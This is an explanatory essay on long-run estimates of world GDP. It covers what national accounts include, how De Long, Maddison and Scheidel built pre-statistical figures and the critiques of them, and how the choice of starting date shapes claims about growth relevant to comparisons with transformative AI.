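# World GDP since the first humans, and its limits as a measure of technological impact

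## What does GDP count, and what could "impact" mean?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a place produces in a year. World GDP, or gross world product, is the sum over all countries. The World Bank puts it at about 180 trillion dollars in 2025, at 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Official GDP statistics are less than a century old, but economists have estimated GDP for much earlier periods, in one case back to one million BC.

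Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use these long series to compare AI with two earlier transitions, the move from foraging to farming and the Industrial Revolution. They use GDP because it measures grain, steel and software in one unit, and because estimates exist for every era. Growth rates also have no currency unit, so one can compare the growth of a farming society with that of an industrial one even though they produced almost none of the same things.

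### What the accounts include

GDP counts only "final" goods and services to avoid double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Sales total $7, but GDP rises by only $4, the price of the bread. Adding up each producer's value added, meaning its sales minus the inputs it bought, also gives $4 (1 + 1 + 2). "Gross" means the total makes no deduction for wear on the mill. Statistical offices around the world follow a common rulebook, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), the sixth version of a standard that goes back more than seventy years.

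A draft of the United Nations' *Introduction* gives the rulebook's test for production, which is whether one person or organisation could supply the thing to another. Sleeping fails the test because nobody can sleep for someone else. Goods that pass it count even when no money changes hands, so statisticians estimate the value of vegetables that a farming family grows and eats. Gathering wild berries or firewood also counts, but the natural growth of an uncultivated forest does not. A band of foragers therefore has a GDP under these rules, which matters for any series that begins before farming.

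The standard leaves out most services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after their own children, even though these pass the test. The exceptions are the work of paid domestic staff and the housing that homeowners in effect rent to themselves. The reasons for leaving out the rest are practical. Unpaid housework has little bearing on inflation or a slump, and large estimated values for it would obscure the market data that policymakers need. Counting it would also make everyone who does housework self-employed, "making unemployment virtually impossible by definition".

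GDP omits a large amount of unpaid household work. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman 2026) values this work in American homes by pricing the hours people spend on it and the equipment they use. In 2024 it made up 16 percent of GDP and 30 percent of consumption when both were extended to include it. Bridgman cites earlier research that found the home's contribution fell a great deal between 1965 and 2003. When a family starts buying meals or childcare it used to provide for itself, GDP rises by more than the amount of food and care does, and some of the growth in those decades may have come from this shift.

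GDP also omits consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay. Users pay nothing for a social network, for example, so GDP doesn't include what it is worth to them. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019) estimated some of these missing values with choice experiments that gave participants a reason to answer honestly. They found that including the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth on their wider measure. That is small compared with annual growth of about 2 percent, but it is the effect of a single product.

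Leisure is missing as well. If a country went from a five-day week to a four-day week and produced a fifth less, its GDP would fall by a fifth, with no entry for the extra day off. The accounts include the doctor's services and the medicine, but not the longer life that people hope to get from them. A draft chapter of the standard, the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, gives the example of a very severe winter combined with an influenza epidemic. People buy more heating and medical care, so GDP may well go up, yet they may feel worse off than the year before, even though they are better off than they would have been without the extra heating and care. When a factory pollutes a river, its output adds to GDP, but the loss to the people downstream may appear nowhere, or only indirectly, as lower rents or higher medical bills.

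### Why governments began to measure it

None of these gaps surprised the people who built the accounts. In 1932, at Senator Robert La Follette's urging, the US Senate ordered a report on national income, a measure closely related to GDP that adds up what people earn from production. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), a history by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, attributes the order to a lack of data that had hampered planning in the First World War and to La Follette's wish to know where federal spending could best relieve the Great Depression. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the Bureau of Foreign and Domestic Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) reached the Senate in January of that year. Until then, according to a history from the College of Coastal Georgia, "no one knew how far the economy had sunk". The new estimates showed a fall of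 30 percent after adjusting for prices.

Kuznets warned in the report that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in Johnston 2026, *Beyond GDP*). In another passage, reproduced by the research group PRIME, he rejected the common inference that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off. He wanted a different measure, and in 1937 he proposed estimates that would subtract whatever does people a disservice, beginning with spending on armaments.

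That idea came at a bad time. In an extract in Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle’s GDP* (2014), the economist Diane Coyle calls welfare "a peacetime luxury", because a government preparing for war needed to know how much the economy could produce, weapons included. Johnston traces the later spread of the accounts through wartime mobilisation in Britain and the United States and then the rebuilding of Europe. The resulting measure is well suited to the question its makers faced, which was how much an industrial economy was producing from one year to the next.

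What GDP counts has also changed. Van de Ven (2022), in course material on the history of the national accounting standard, notes that the 1993 version began to treat computer software, mineral exploration and artistic originals as investment. Such changes can raise measured GDP without anyone producing more, so statisticians have to revise older figures to keep the series consistent.

### Real GDP and international dollars

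If an economy makes only bread, and bakes 100 loaves at $1.00 each in the first year and 102 loaves at $1.10 each in the second, its nominal GDP, which uses each year's prices, rises from $100 to $112.20, or about 12 percent. Its real GDP, which removes the price change, rises by 2 percent. This correction is simple for one product, but for millions of products whose prices move in different directions it requires a price index, which is an average of price changes, and the choice of index can change the answer.

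GDP per person is GDP divided by population, and it can grow much more slowly than GDP itself. According to World Bank figures, real world GDP grew by about 3.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2025, while GDP per person grew by about 2.2 percent; the rest was population growth. In a Malthusian economy, where population growth eventually absorbs any extra output, total GDP can rise for thousands of years without making the average person richer. A tenfold rise in output over some ancient period may therefore reflect little more than population growth.

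Comparing countries is also difficult because the same money buys more in some places than in others. Our World in Data's *What are international dollars?* (2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee that costs $5 in the United States and about 85 rupees in India, or roughly $1 at the exchange rate. Someone with 8,500 rupees can buy 100 cups in India, but only 20 in the United States after exchanging the rupees for $100. Based on coffee alone, 17 rupees buy as much in India as $1 buys in the United States. That ratio is called purchasing power parity, or PPP. Dividing 8,500 rupees by 17 gives 500 international dollars, enough for 100 cups at the American price.

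An international dollar buys the same amount in every country as a US dollar bought in the United States in a stated year. The calculation uses the prices of thousands of goods and services in more than 170 countries, which the International Comparison Program collects under the World Bank's lead. In 2023, GDP per person in the United States was 29 times that of India at market exchange rates, but about 8 times in international dollars.

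International dollars also affect world totals. They give poorer countries more weight than exchange rates do, so when those countries grow faster than rich ones, world GDP grows faster in international dollars. The series behind Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses 2021 international dollars, while older estimates often use those of 1990 or 2011, so the figures can't be compared without conversion.

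PPPs assume that people in different places buy comparable things, but often they do not, and more data cannot fully fix this. A rural worker in Ethiopia may live on teff, a local grain, and one in Thailand on rice, and neither can easily buy the other's staple. An essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes the economists Angus Deaton and Alan Heston, who wrote in 2010 that parts of the PPP exercise are "close to being impossible in theory". The problem is worse in comparisons with the past, when most of what people buy today did not exist.

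### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

Growth compounds, since each year's increase applies to a total that already contains the earlier ones. An economy growing at 2 percent a year is 1.02 times as large after one year, 1.02 × 1.02 times as large after two, and 1.02 to the power *t* after *t* years. It has doubled when that number reaches 2:

*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.02 = 0.6931 / 0.0198 ≈ 35 years

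For low growth rates, dividing 70 by the annual percentage gives roughly the number of years GDP takes to double. Small differences in the rate produce very large differences in GDP over a century.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.1 |
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 |
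| 3% | 23 years | 19 |
| 10% | 7 years | about 13,800 |

A technology can raise the level of GDP without permanently raising its growth rate. One that makes an economy 20 percent larger over ten years and then has no further effect adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during those years, after which growth returns to its old rate. A technology that permanently lifts growth from 2 to 3 percent has a smaller effect in its first decade, but after fifty years the economy is 63 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening.

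Long series are hard to read on an ordinary chart. When something doubles at a steady pace, the latest doubling takes up half the height of the graph, so the line looks flat for a long time and then shoots up near the right-hand edge, whatever date the chart ends on. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady growth becomes a straight line, which bends upward only if the growth rate rises. Most arguments about the great transitions are about such bends.

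### Four meanings of impact

People who disagree about how much a technology changed the world sometimes mean different things by "impact". One meaning is how much more people produce because of the technology. GDP addresses this most directly, but the answer still depends on whether the gain is in total or per-person output, and on the baseline, such as the year before the technology arrived or a world that never got it.

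Another person may take "impact" to mean better lives, including health, free time and safety. GDP is connected to these, because the price a buyer is willing to pay reflects some benefit to that buyer, but the connection is loose for the reasons above. The United Nations chapter disclaims any view that real GDP is the preferred or appropriate measure of welfare. For example, farming could have multiplied the world's output many times by feeding more people, while leaving a typical farmer no better fed than a forager.

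Technology also gives people power over nature or over other people. Power over nature means being able to do physical things that were impossible before, such as crossing an ocean in hours or preventing smallpox. Power over people depends partly on who has the technology first. GDP counts a weapon at roughly what it cost to make, which is a poor guide to what its owner can force a rival to do. Output and power are still connected, because the side that can produce more has a great advantage in a long industrial war. This is partly why wartime governments found national accounts useful.

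The last meaning is speed, or how quickly one way of living replaces another. Growth rates and doubling times are the usual proxies, and some definitions of transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world would match or exceed that of the agricultural or industrial revolution) use a threshold for GDP growth. But an economy can replace half its occupations and most of its products while its total output barely changes. Output can also double too slowly for anyone to notice. At 0.01 percent a year, it grows by less than 1 percent in a long human lifetime but doubles in about 6,900 years.

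## How can anyone know what the world produced before statistics existed?

Economists usually estimate world GDP before 1820 by multiplying the number of people alive by how much the average person produced. Most of the world has no direct records of either for that period. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and spread during the nineteenth, and national accounts came later.

The economist Brad De Long built the longest series of world GDP, which starts in one million BC. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long, 1998) takes population from a series by the economist Michael Kremer, and income per head since 1820 from Angus Maddison, a British economist known for his estimates of past world output. De Long had no data on income per head before 1820.

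### Income from population growth

De Long compared world population growth with Maddison's figures for income per head from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 international dollars. This linear relationship accounted for most of the variation (an adjusted R-squared of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect fit). De Long then used it to estimate income in earlier periods from their population growth. A period in which population grew by 0.1 percent a year was estimated to have an income per head about $117 higher than a period with no growth.

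The reasoning is Malthusian. If people have more than they need to survive, more of their children live, so fast population growth is a sign of plenty. According to a later version of the paper, published by the research organisation Equitable Growth (2014), a well-fed preindustrial population can roughly double every generation, or grow by about 2.5 percent a year, as European settlers did in the Americas. Between 5000 BC and 1345 the world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year. De Long, who says of the method that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air", concludes that most people lived barely above subsistence.

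One weakness is that the line extends far outside the data behind it. In De Long's own table, population grew by roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percent a year between 1850 and 1940, but by about 0.2 percent or less in every period before 1500. Population can also grow slowly for reasons other than poverty. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian, objects that foraging and early farming societies had many ways of limiting births. A plague can also stop a population from growing even if the survivors have plenty of land and food, and De Long's rule would still assign them a low income.

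The alternative, which De Long attributes to Maddison, is to assume slow growth rates. From 1500 to 1820, the assumed growth in income per head is zero in Asia and Africa, 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2 percent a year in Western Europe. De Long extended this by holding income per head constant at close to subsistence before 1500. Maddison put subsistence at $400 a year.

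De Long published three series. The preferred one infers early income from population growth and, following an argument by the economist William Nordhaus, adds a fourfold adjustment for goods that did not exist in 1800. The "ex-Nordhaus" series omits that adjustment. The third keeps it but holds income constant before 1500. All three give the same figure for 1990, so the adjustment lowers the figures for earlier years.

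| Year | Population (millions) | Income per head, ex-Nordhaus ($) | World GDP, preferred ($ billions) | World GDP, ex-Nordhaus ($ billions) | World GDP, constant income before 1500 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 340 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 344 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 381 | 0.51 | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 471 | 6.35 | 23.6 | 5.73 |
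| AD 1 | 170 | 404 | 18.5 | 68.7 | 19.5 |
| 1000 | 265 | 494 | 35.3 | 131 | 30.4 |
| 1500 | 425 | 512 | 58.7 | 218 | 48.7 |
| 1800 | 900 | 722 | 175 | 650 | 189 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,263 | 1,103 | 2,052 | 1,103 |
| 1990 | 5,292 | 5,204 | 27,540 | 27,540 | 27,540 |

Adjusting for new goods changes the early totals almost fourfold, while whether income is inferred or assumed constant changes them by less than a third.

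### Where the population figures come from

Any error in a population estimate carries over directly into the GDP estimate. De Long thought the choice of population series hardly mattered because nearly all long-run estimates are close together, though he warned that this agreement doesn't make them correct. The exception in his comparison is Blaxter's (1986) estimate for around 5000 BC, which is about eight times as high as the others. Kremer's series has 5 million people at that date, so Blaxter's figure implies about 40 million. Starting from 40 million instead of 5 million would mean that the population grew only about fourfold by AD 1, rather than 34-fold.

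The estimates agree partly because researchers copied from one another. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* traces most of Kremer's figures to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. Maddison also used the atlas heavily for the years before 1500, as did the makers of HYDE, a widely used database of past population and land use. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from decades earlier, and for the period before 10,000 BC they reasoned partly from the population density of modern gorillas.

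Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones arrived at the numbers in their atlas. Sometimes they started from a country's first census and worked backwards. That can succeed if parish registers or similar records show births and deaths, as they do in England from 1541, but most countries have no such records. For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet its population figures begin in 400 BC. Its figures for Austria rise by exactly 250,000 in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. For 35 percent of countries, it gives the same growth between AD 1 and 1000.

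Two of the authors' other habits matter more for GDP. They preferred a low world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted the exponential curve they expected population to follow. And where they had no population evidence, they often based their estimates on what sort of economy they thought a place had and how many people it could feed. Guinnane points out that this makes the figures a poor test of economic growth, because they already depend on assumptions about the economy.

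HYDE's stated uncertainty is 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 95 percent for 10,000 BC, and a second set of ranges is twice as wide. Population estimates for the Americas are uncertain even for the centuries just before European contact. Early twentieth-century estimates for North America north of Mexico City ran from 1.2 million to 18 million people, and later work cited by Guinnane lowered only the upper end, to 6.1 million.

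For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer used population figures that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. The economist Robin Hanson replaced them with estimates from genetics in his study of long-run growth. Geneticists can estimate when the mutations that people carry today first appeared, and a period in which many of them appeared may have had a larger population. Newberry considers the method still too crude to determine the size of the world's population.

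### Turning Roman wheat into dollars

Rome is one of the best documented ancient economies, but estimates of its GDP still depend on a handful of prices and wages. Earlier economists often valued Roman wheat at 3 sesterces per *modius* (about 6.5 kg). That figure comes from the historian Tacitus, who wrote that Nero lowered the price in the capital to 3 sesterces after the great fire of AD 64. It may be a poor guide to prices in ordinary years or in other places. Other surviving prices range from 2 to about 8 sesterces. Only Egypt has a series of prices, and wheat was unusually cheap there because Egypt exported it.

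Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income in the Roman Empire*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring in wheat for as long as possible. They estimated Roman GDP per person in the mid-second century in several ways.

On the spending side, the cheapest basket of food, clothing, heat and shelter, plus a share of taxes and investment, was worth 390 kg of wheat per person a year. Since many Romans lived better than that, 390 kg is a floor. A more comfortable basket was worth 940 kg, which Scheidel and Friesen treat as a probable ceiling. A middle estimate, adapted from earlier work, was 620 kg.

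The income estimate starts from the wages of unskilled workers, which were worth 3.7 kg of wheat a day in Egyptian papyri from the first and second centuries, 3.8 kg in papyri from the third century, and 3.6 kg in an edict on prices that the emperor Diocletian issued in 301. At 3.7 kg a day, someone who worked 225 to 250 days earned 833 to 925 kg a year. If 40 percent of people worked, that was 333 to 370 kg per inhabitant. Adding elite and state income gives 489 to 604 kg per inhabitant, which is probably too low because it omits the extra earnings of craftsmen and merchants.

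As another check, Scheidel and Friesen looked at six later preindustrial economies, where the income per member of a landless labourer's family was typically about 64 percent of GDP per head. They put the Roman figure for this income at 436 kg, or 30 percent above subsistence. Dividing that by 0.64 gives a GDP per head of 681 kg, and they settled on about 680 kg.

The last step brings in Maddison's $400. If subsistence was 390 kg of wheat and was worth $400, then Roman GDP per head was

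680 / 390 × $400 ≈ $700

With subsistence at $350, the result falls to about $610. Scheidel and Friesen also compared Rome with England in 1688, where the average income was about 1,550 kg of wheat, or $1,411 by Maddison's estimate. That comparison gives about $620 for Rome. The dollar figure therefore depends on Maddison's work, even though the wheat evidence is separate from it.

Scheidel and Friesen call the exercise "controlled conjecture", and they control it largely by assuming that Rome resembled other preindustrial societies. The archaeologist Kim Bowes has argued that their estimates agree because they are not really independent. Scheidel replied in *Roman economic performance and inequality* (2022) that a separate model of Roman inequality, built from early modern European data, gave compatible results. This answers only part of the objection, because that model also depends on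 Rome having been like later societies.

Scheidel concedes that the 2009 article should have shown how errors multiply when uncertain numbers are combined. A new simulation drew the empire's population from a range of 60 to 90 million and income per head from a range of $1,125 to $1,700 in 2011 dollars. Its central estimate for total GDP was $100 billion, with 95 percent of results between $81 billion and $122 billion. The 2009 article had put the total at $87 billion. The true uncertainty could be wider, because Scheidel had to choose the limits of the ranges and based the upper limit on income on a comparison with early modern Europe. Maddison put the Roman population at only 44 million, and Milanovic (2019), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, puts the middle of the scholarly range at 50 to 60 million for the early first century.

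According to Asterisk, this estimate is the only source for the AD 1 incomes in the Maddison Project, the database that Maddison's colleagues have run since his death in 2010. The latest release lists $1,407 per head for Roman Italy and $1,116 for Egypt, in 2011 dollars. Scheidel and Friesen, however, studied a period more than a century after AD 1.

### Clark's attack on the early figures

In *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's 2007 book *Contours of the World Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls all the estimates for years before 1820 "fictions". In a longer version of the review, he compares them to the holy relics that medieval pedlars sold around Europe.

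Clark mainly objects to the $400 that Maddison used as a subsistence income. Maddison never explained the figure, yet 26 of the 27 incomes he gave for countries and regions in AD 1000 fall between $400 and $450. By 1820, when better data exist, nearly every society is well above that level, so the series has to show growth in between. Clark writes that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, the series would show no growth from AD 1 to 1820.

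Clark also thinks $400 is far too low. At American prices in 1990, it would have bought about three-quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, or 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left for clothes or fuel. Anthropologists recorded a median intake of 2,340 kilocalories a day among modern foragers and shifting cultivators, much of it from meat, which costs more than bread. Clark estimates that this diet alone is worth at least twice Maddison's subsistence figure.

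English wages also suggest that medieval incomes were well above $400 per head. Clark calculates that in a society with a GDP of $400 per head, an unskilled labourer would earn enough to buy about 1.55 kg of bread a day. English farm labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kg in 1209 and 9 kg in the 1440s. The calculation assumes 300 days of work a year, and some economic historians believe that medieval labourers worked much less than their descendants did. But even at 150 days, the wage of the 1440s would imply an income of nearly three times $400 on Clark's other assumptions. The length of the working year matters more to whether England grew richer between 1300 and 1800, a question Clark says is still in dispute.

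Maddison filled many of the gaps between AD 1000 and 1820 with assumed growth rates. In his estimates, income per head in Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland grows by exactly 0.170 percent a year from 1500 to 1820. Italy's income per head is $1,100 in 1500, 1600 and 1700, apparently because the share of Italians living in towns barely changed, although other research found that real wages in the north and centre fell by almost half between 1500 and 1800. Clark doubts that the share of people living in towns is a good guide to income. Men's wills show that 40 percent of English men already worked outside farming and other primary production around 1570, when few people lived in towns.

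### The reply, and the revisions

Maddison's defenders mostly accept that the early numbers are rough. A reply in *World Economics* describes his work as "less about right or wrong" than about improving estimates as data and methods allow. On this view, a number is useful because it exposes an assumption that others can then challenge. Scheidel adds that historians who avoid numbers still make claims about quantity when they call a society "prosperous", and that scholars of Greece and Rome have tended to exaggerate what those societies achieved. He also notes that such estimates predate modern GDP, since William Petty and Gregory King were estimating England's income in the seventeenth century.

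The British figures support this defence. Asterisk reports that new estimates by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and coauthors replaced them in 2015, after Clark's attack. *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2014), a review of new research, had already reassessed early modern incomes in Western Europe and confirmed Maddison's levels for Asia. But such corrections need records. England has records of wages from 1209 and wills from the sixteenth century, and Clark doubts that anyone could agree on figures for medieval Finland or Nepal when even the English ones remain in dispute.

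*Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), the project's current version, covers 169 countries up to 2022. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), it includes series for 13 countries that begin centuries before the Industrial Revolution. These series show earlier growth in some places, but the world economy as a whole speeds up only after 1820.

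Most of the release's changes in method concern benchmarks, the years for which researchers directly compare income levels across countries. They then use growth rates to fill in other years. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested three approaches and kept Maddison's 1990 benchmark for the historical figures. They added a 2011 benchmark for the years after 1990 and a new comparison of the United States and Britain in 1909. Our World in Data (2025) describes this comparison as the most important correction to the figures before 1940. Maddison's original data had the United States overtaking Britain in the early twentieth century, a result that other researchers had questioned. These changes improve the modern estimates but do little for the ancient ones, which are limited more by missing evidence than by method.

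### A population series in other units

Before 1500, then, world GDP is mostly a count of people expressed in dollars. In the series with constant income this is exactly true, since each year's GDP is the population multiplied by $115, the near-subsistence income that De Long assigned to every year up to 1500. De Long's own method adds a little variation. Leaving out new goods, it amounts to roughly

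GDP = *P* × ($340 + $1,165 × *g*)

where *P* is population and *g* is its growth rate in percent per year. The two dollar amounts come from a line fitted to data after 1820, and everything else comes from the population series. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population in De Long's table rises 106-fold and income per head only 1.5-fold.

The way De Long's series was built limits what anyone can test with it. Income per head in the series hardly rose for 11,000 years, but that can't confirm that early economies were Malthusian, because De Long used a Malthusian rule to produce those incomes. The series is also a poor test of Kremer's theory that larger populations produce more ideas and so grow faster, because it relies largely on the population figures that Kremer himself had used. Those figures aren't neutral either, since McEvedy and Jones chose some of them to fit a smooth curve.

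Newberry rejects the constant-income series because it assumes the answer, and prefers De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment. From that series and the Maddison Project, Newberry concludes that income per head had a single great transition, at the Industrial Revolution. But De Long's rule also makes it almost impossible for the series to show an earlier jump in income. A jump would appear only if population had grown fast for a long period. If people had enjoyed extra output as meat, leisure or better houses without having more surviving children, it would not appear.

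Support for the Malthusian view has to come from evidence that is not derived from population figures. Skeletons are one source, because well-fed children grow taller. De Long's 2014 text cites an average height of 63 inches (160 cm) for preindustrial men as a sign of severe poverty. Book and Sword disputes this and puts typical men in premodern Europe and the Mediterranean at 165 to 170 cm. Clark's figures fall within the higher range, with a median of 166 cm for various societies in AD 1000 and before, compared with 168 cm in England around 1820. Height also depends on disease and ancestry, so it is an imperfect measure of income. Still, Clark's comparison suggests that living standards changed little over a very long time, without relying on the GDP estimates that Clark rejects.

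## How much has world output grown, and how far does the answer depend on where one starts?

In De Long's preferred series, world output grew about 3.6 million-fold between one million BC and 2000, and 234-fold between 1800 and 2000. Writers quote both kinds of figure as the size of economic growth, but each depends on the starting date and on counting total output instead of output per head. The table gives De Long's figures in 1990 international dollars, and the last row extends them with World Bank data.

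| Year | Population (millions) | Output per head ($) | World GDP ($ billions) | Growth per year since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 92 | 0.0115 | – | – |
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 92 | 0.092 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 93 | 0.37 | 0.0005% | 140,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 109 | 18.5 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 195 | 175 | 0.125% | 550 years |
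| 1900 | 1,625 | 679 | 1,103 | 1.9% | 38 years |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 6,539 | 41,017 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 2025 | about 8,200 | about 11,400 | about 94,000 | 3.4% | 21 years |

The GDP figures for the two earliest dates are population multiplied by output per head. De Long rounds the first to 0.01, and using that rounded figure would give growth of 4.1 million-fold instead of 3.6 million-fold.

World output doubled almost 22 times between one million BC and 2000. About 14 of those doublings came before 1800 and took nearly the whole million years, while the other eight took two centuries.

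### Extending the series to 2025

The World Bank puts world GDP at $78.8 trillion in 2000 and $180 trillion in 2025, in 2021 international dollars. De Long's figure for 2000 is $41 trillion, in 1990 dollars. Dividing the World Bank's 2025 figure by De Long's figure for one million BC gives growth of almost 16 million-fold. That is about twice what the two sources support, because they use dollars of different years.

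The usual solution is to carry over growth rates but not dollar levels. Our World in Data starts its long series from the World Bank's figure for 1990, works back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and uses Maddison's own growth rates before that. The last row of the table applies the same method forward. It multiplies De Long's $41 trillion for 2000 by 2.29, the World Bank's growth factor for 2000 to 2025, to get about $94 trillion in De Long's dollars.

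The estimate for 2025 depends somewhat on the year in which the two series are joined. De Long was writing in 1998 with Maddison data that ended in 1992, so his figure for 2000 is a projection. It implies growth of 49 percent during the 1990s, or 39 percent without his adjustment for new goods, whereas the World Bank measured 32 percent. Joining the series in 1990 gives about $83 trillion for 2025. The difference is noticeable for a modern statistic but tiny compared with the uncertainty about Stone Age output.

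A third figure for 2025, $118 trillion, comes from World Bank data on the page *Gross Domestic Product for World* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. It is in current US dollars at market exchange rates. By this measure the world economy grew by 6 percent in 2025, compared with 3.4 percent in constant international dollars. Inflation and currency movements affect the 6 percent rate, so it is the wrong one to compare with De Long's.

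### When did humans begin?

The next table shows how many times larger each quantity was in 2000 than at each starting date. The third column leaves out De Long's adjustment for new goods.

| Starting date | Total output, preferred series | Total output, without new goods | Population | Output per head, preferred series | Average growth of total output per year, preferred series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
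| 1,000,000 BC | 3,600,000 | 900,000 | 50,000 | 71 | 0.0015% |
| 300,000 BC | 450,000 | 110,000 | 6,300 | 71 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 BC | 110,000 | 28,000 | 1,600 | 70 | 0.1% |
| AD 1 | 2,200 | 560 | 37 | 60 | 0.4% |
| 1800 | 234 | 59 | 7 | 34 | 2.8% |
| 1900 | 37 | 19 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 3.7% |

An earlier start gives a larger multiple and a lower average growth rate. "Since the emergence of humans" could refer to several starting dates. The genus *Homo* is more than two million years old, so one million BC falls in the middle of its history, and the people in De Long's table at that date were *Homo erectus* and its relatives. If "humans" means *Homo sapiens*, the start is much later. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) dates the earliest fully modern skeletons to about 200,000 years ago, but researchers have since dated Moroccan fossils with many modern features to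 about 300,000 years ago.

Someone who cares about language or modern thinking might start later still, but neither leaves fossils that would date it. Dow and Reed mention a disputed view that modern human brains are only 40,000 years old. Interpolating in De Long's series suggests that world output has grown about 140,000-fold since then, which is not far from the figure for 10,000 BC.

A later start can even produce a larger multiple if the estimate of the starting population is lower. *How Much Wealthier Are We Today þan Our Counterparts of the Past* (De Long 2022) begins 75,000 years ago with 5,000 people, each with an income of $1,200 a year. By 2010 there were 6.9 billion people with an average income of $11,600. Total output therefore grew about 13 million-fold, far more than the 1998 series shows since one million BC. Most of the gap comes from the starting population, since interpolating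 the 1998 series gives about 2.7 million people for the same date.

The two population figures measure different things. According to De Long, nearly all of today's human ancestry comes from the 5,000. Other people were alive at the time, including members of other human species with whom descendants of the 5,000 later had children. World GDP should count the output of everyone alive, so 5,000 is a poor starting point. De Long writes that his oldest population figures can barely be called guesses.

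Even if the early numbers were right, much of the growth they show might have little to do with technology. According to Dow and Reed, researchers typically estimated early world population by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population density of modern foragers. The estimate therefore rises whenever people reach a new continent. Some of those journeys required inventions, such as boats or warm clothing, but others became possible because the climate changed.

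Better evidence would be a rising population within one region whose natural resources stayed the same. Dow and Reed reviewed archaeological studies of places including western Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania, and found long periods of stable population and swings that followed changes in climate. They conclude that growth before farming was usually centred on zero. The effect of compounding supports this conclusion, since growth of just 0.01 percent a year would have made the economy about 180 million times larger over 190,000 years.

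Moving the starting date from 10,000 BC back to one million BC multiplies the growth figure by 32, and all but about 1 percent of that increase is population growth among foragers. Anyone interested in technology therefore has good reason to start at 10,000 BC. Population figures for that date are still rough, but less of the growth since then can be due to migration into empty land.

Growth in output per head depends much less on which prehistoric date one starts from. Output per head rises 71-fold from one million BC and 70-fold from 10,000 BC. The two figures are close because all early incomes in the series are near subsistence.

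### Multiples and differences

Annual world output rose 50-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, while farming spread, but this added only about $18 billion. Between 1995 and 2000 it rose by 22 percent, which added about $7,400 billion, or about 400 times as much.

Multiples are better than differences for judging how much a society changed relative to what it had before. An extra $18 billion would be negligible in modern world GDP, but in the ancient world it fed another 166 million people. Differences also favour the latest period almost automatically, because an economy growing at a steady 3 percent adds more every year than the year before, even if its technology and institutions are changing no faster. Growth in 2025 was ordinary, yet the world added about $3.1 trillion in De Long's dollars, roughly its entire output in 1940.

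Absolute differences in output are useful when the physical amount matters. The strain on a mine or a river depends on the tonnes of ore removed or waste added, however large the economy was beforehand. Growth of 3 percent in a very large economy may therefore add more strain than a doubling of a small one.

A growth multiple that starts in prehistory is also only as accurate as the prehistoric estimate, while the absolute difference depends almost entirely on present output. If 250,000 people were alive in one million BC instead of 125,000, the multiple since then would fall by half, to 1.8 million, but the $41 trillion difference would shrink by only about $12 million.

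### Total output and output per head

Total output can grow by the same multiple through very different mixes of population growth and growth in output per head. From 10,000 BC to AD 1, population rose about 42-fold and output per head by 17 percent. From 1800 to 2000, population rose sevenfold and output per head 34-fold, or about 8.5-fold without the adjustment for new goods.

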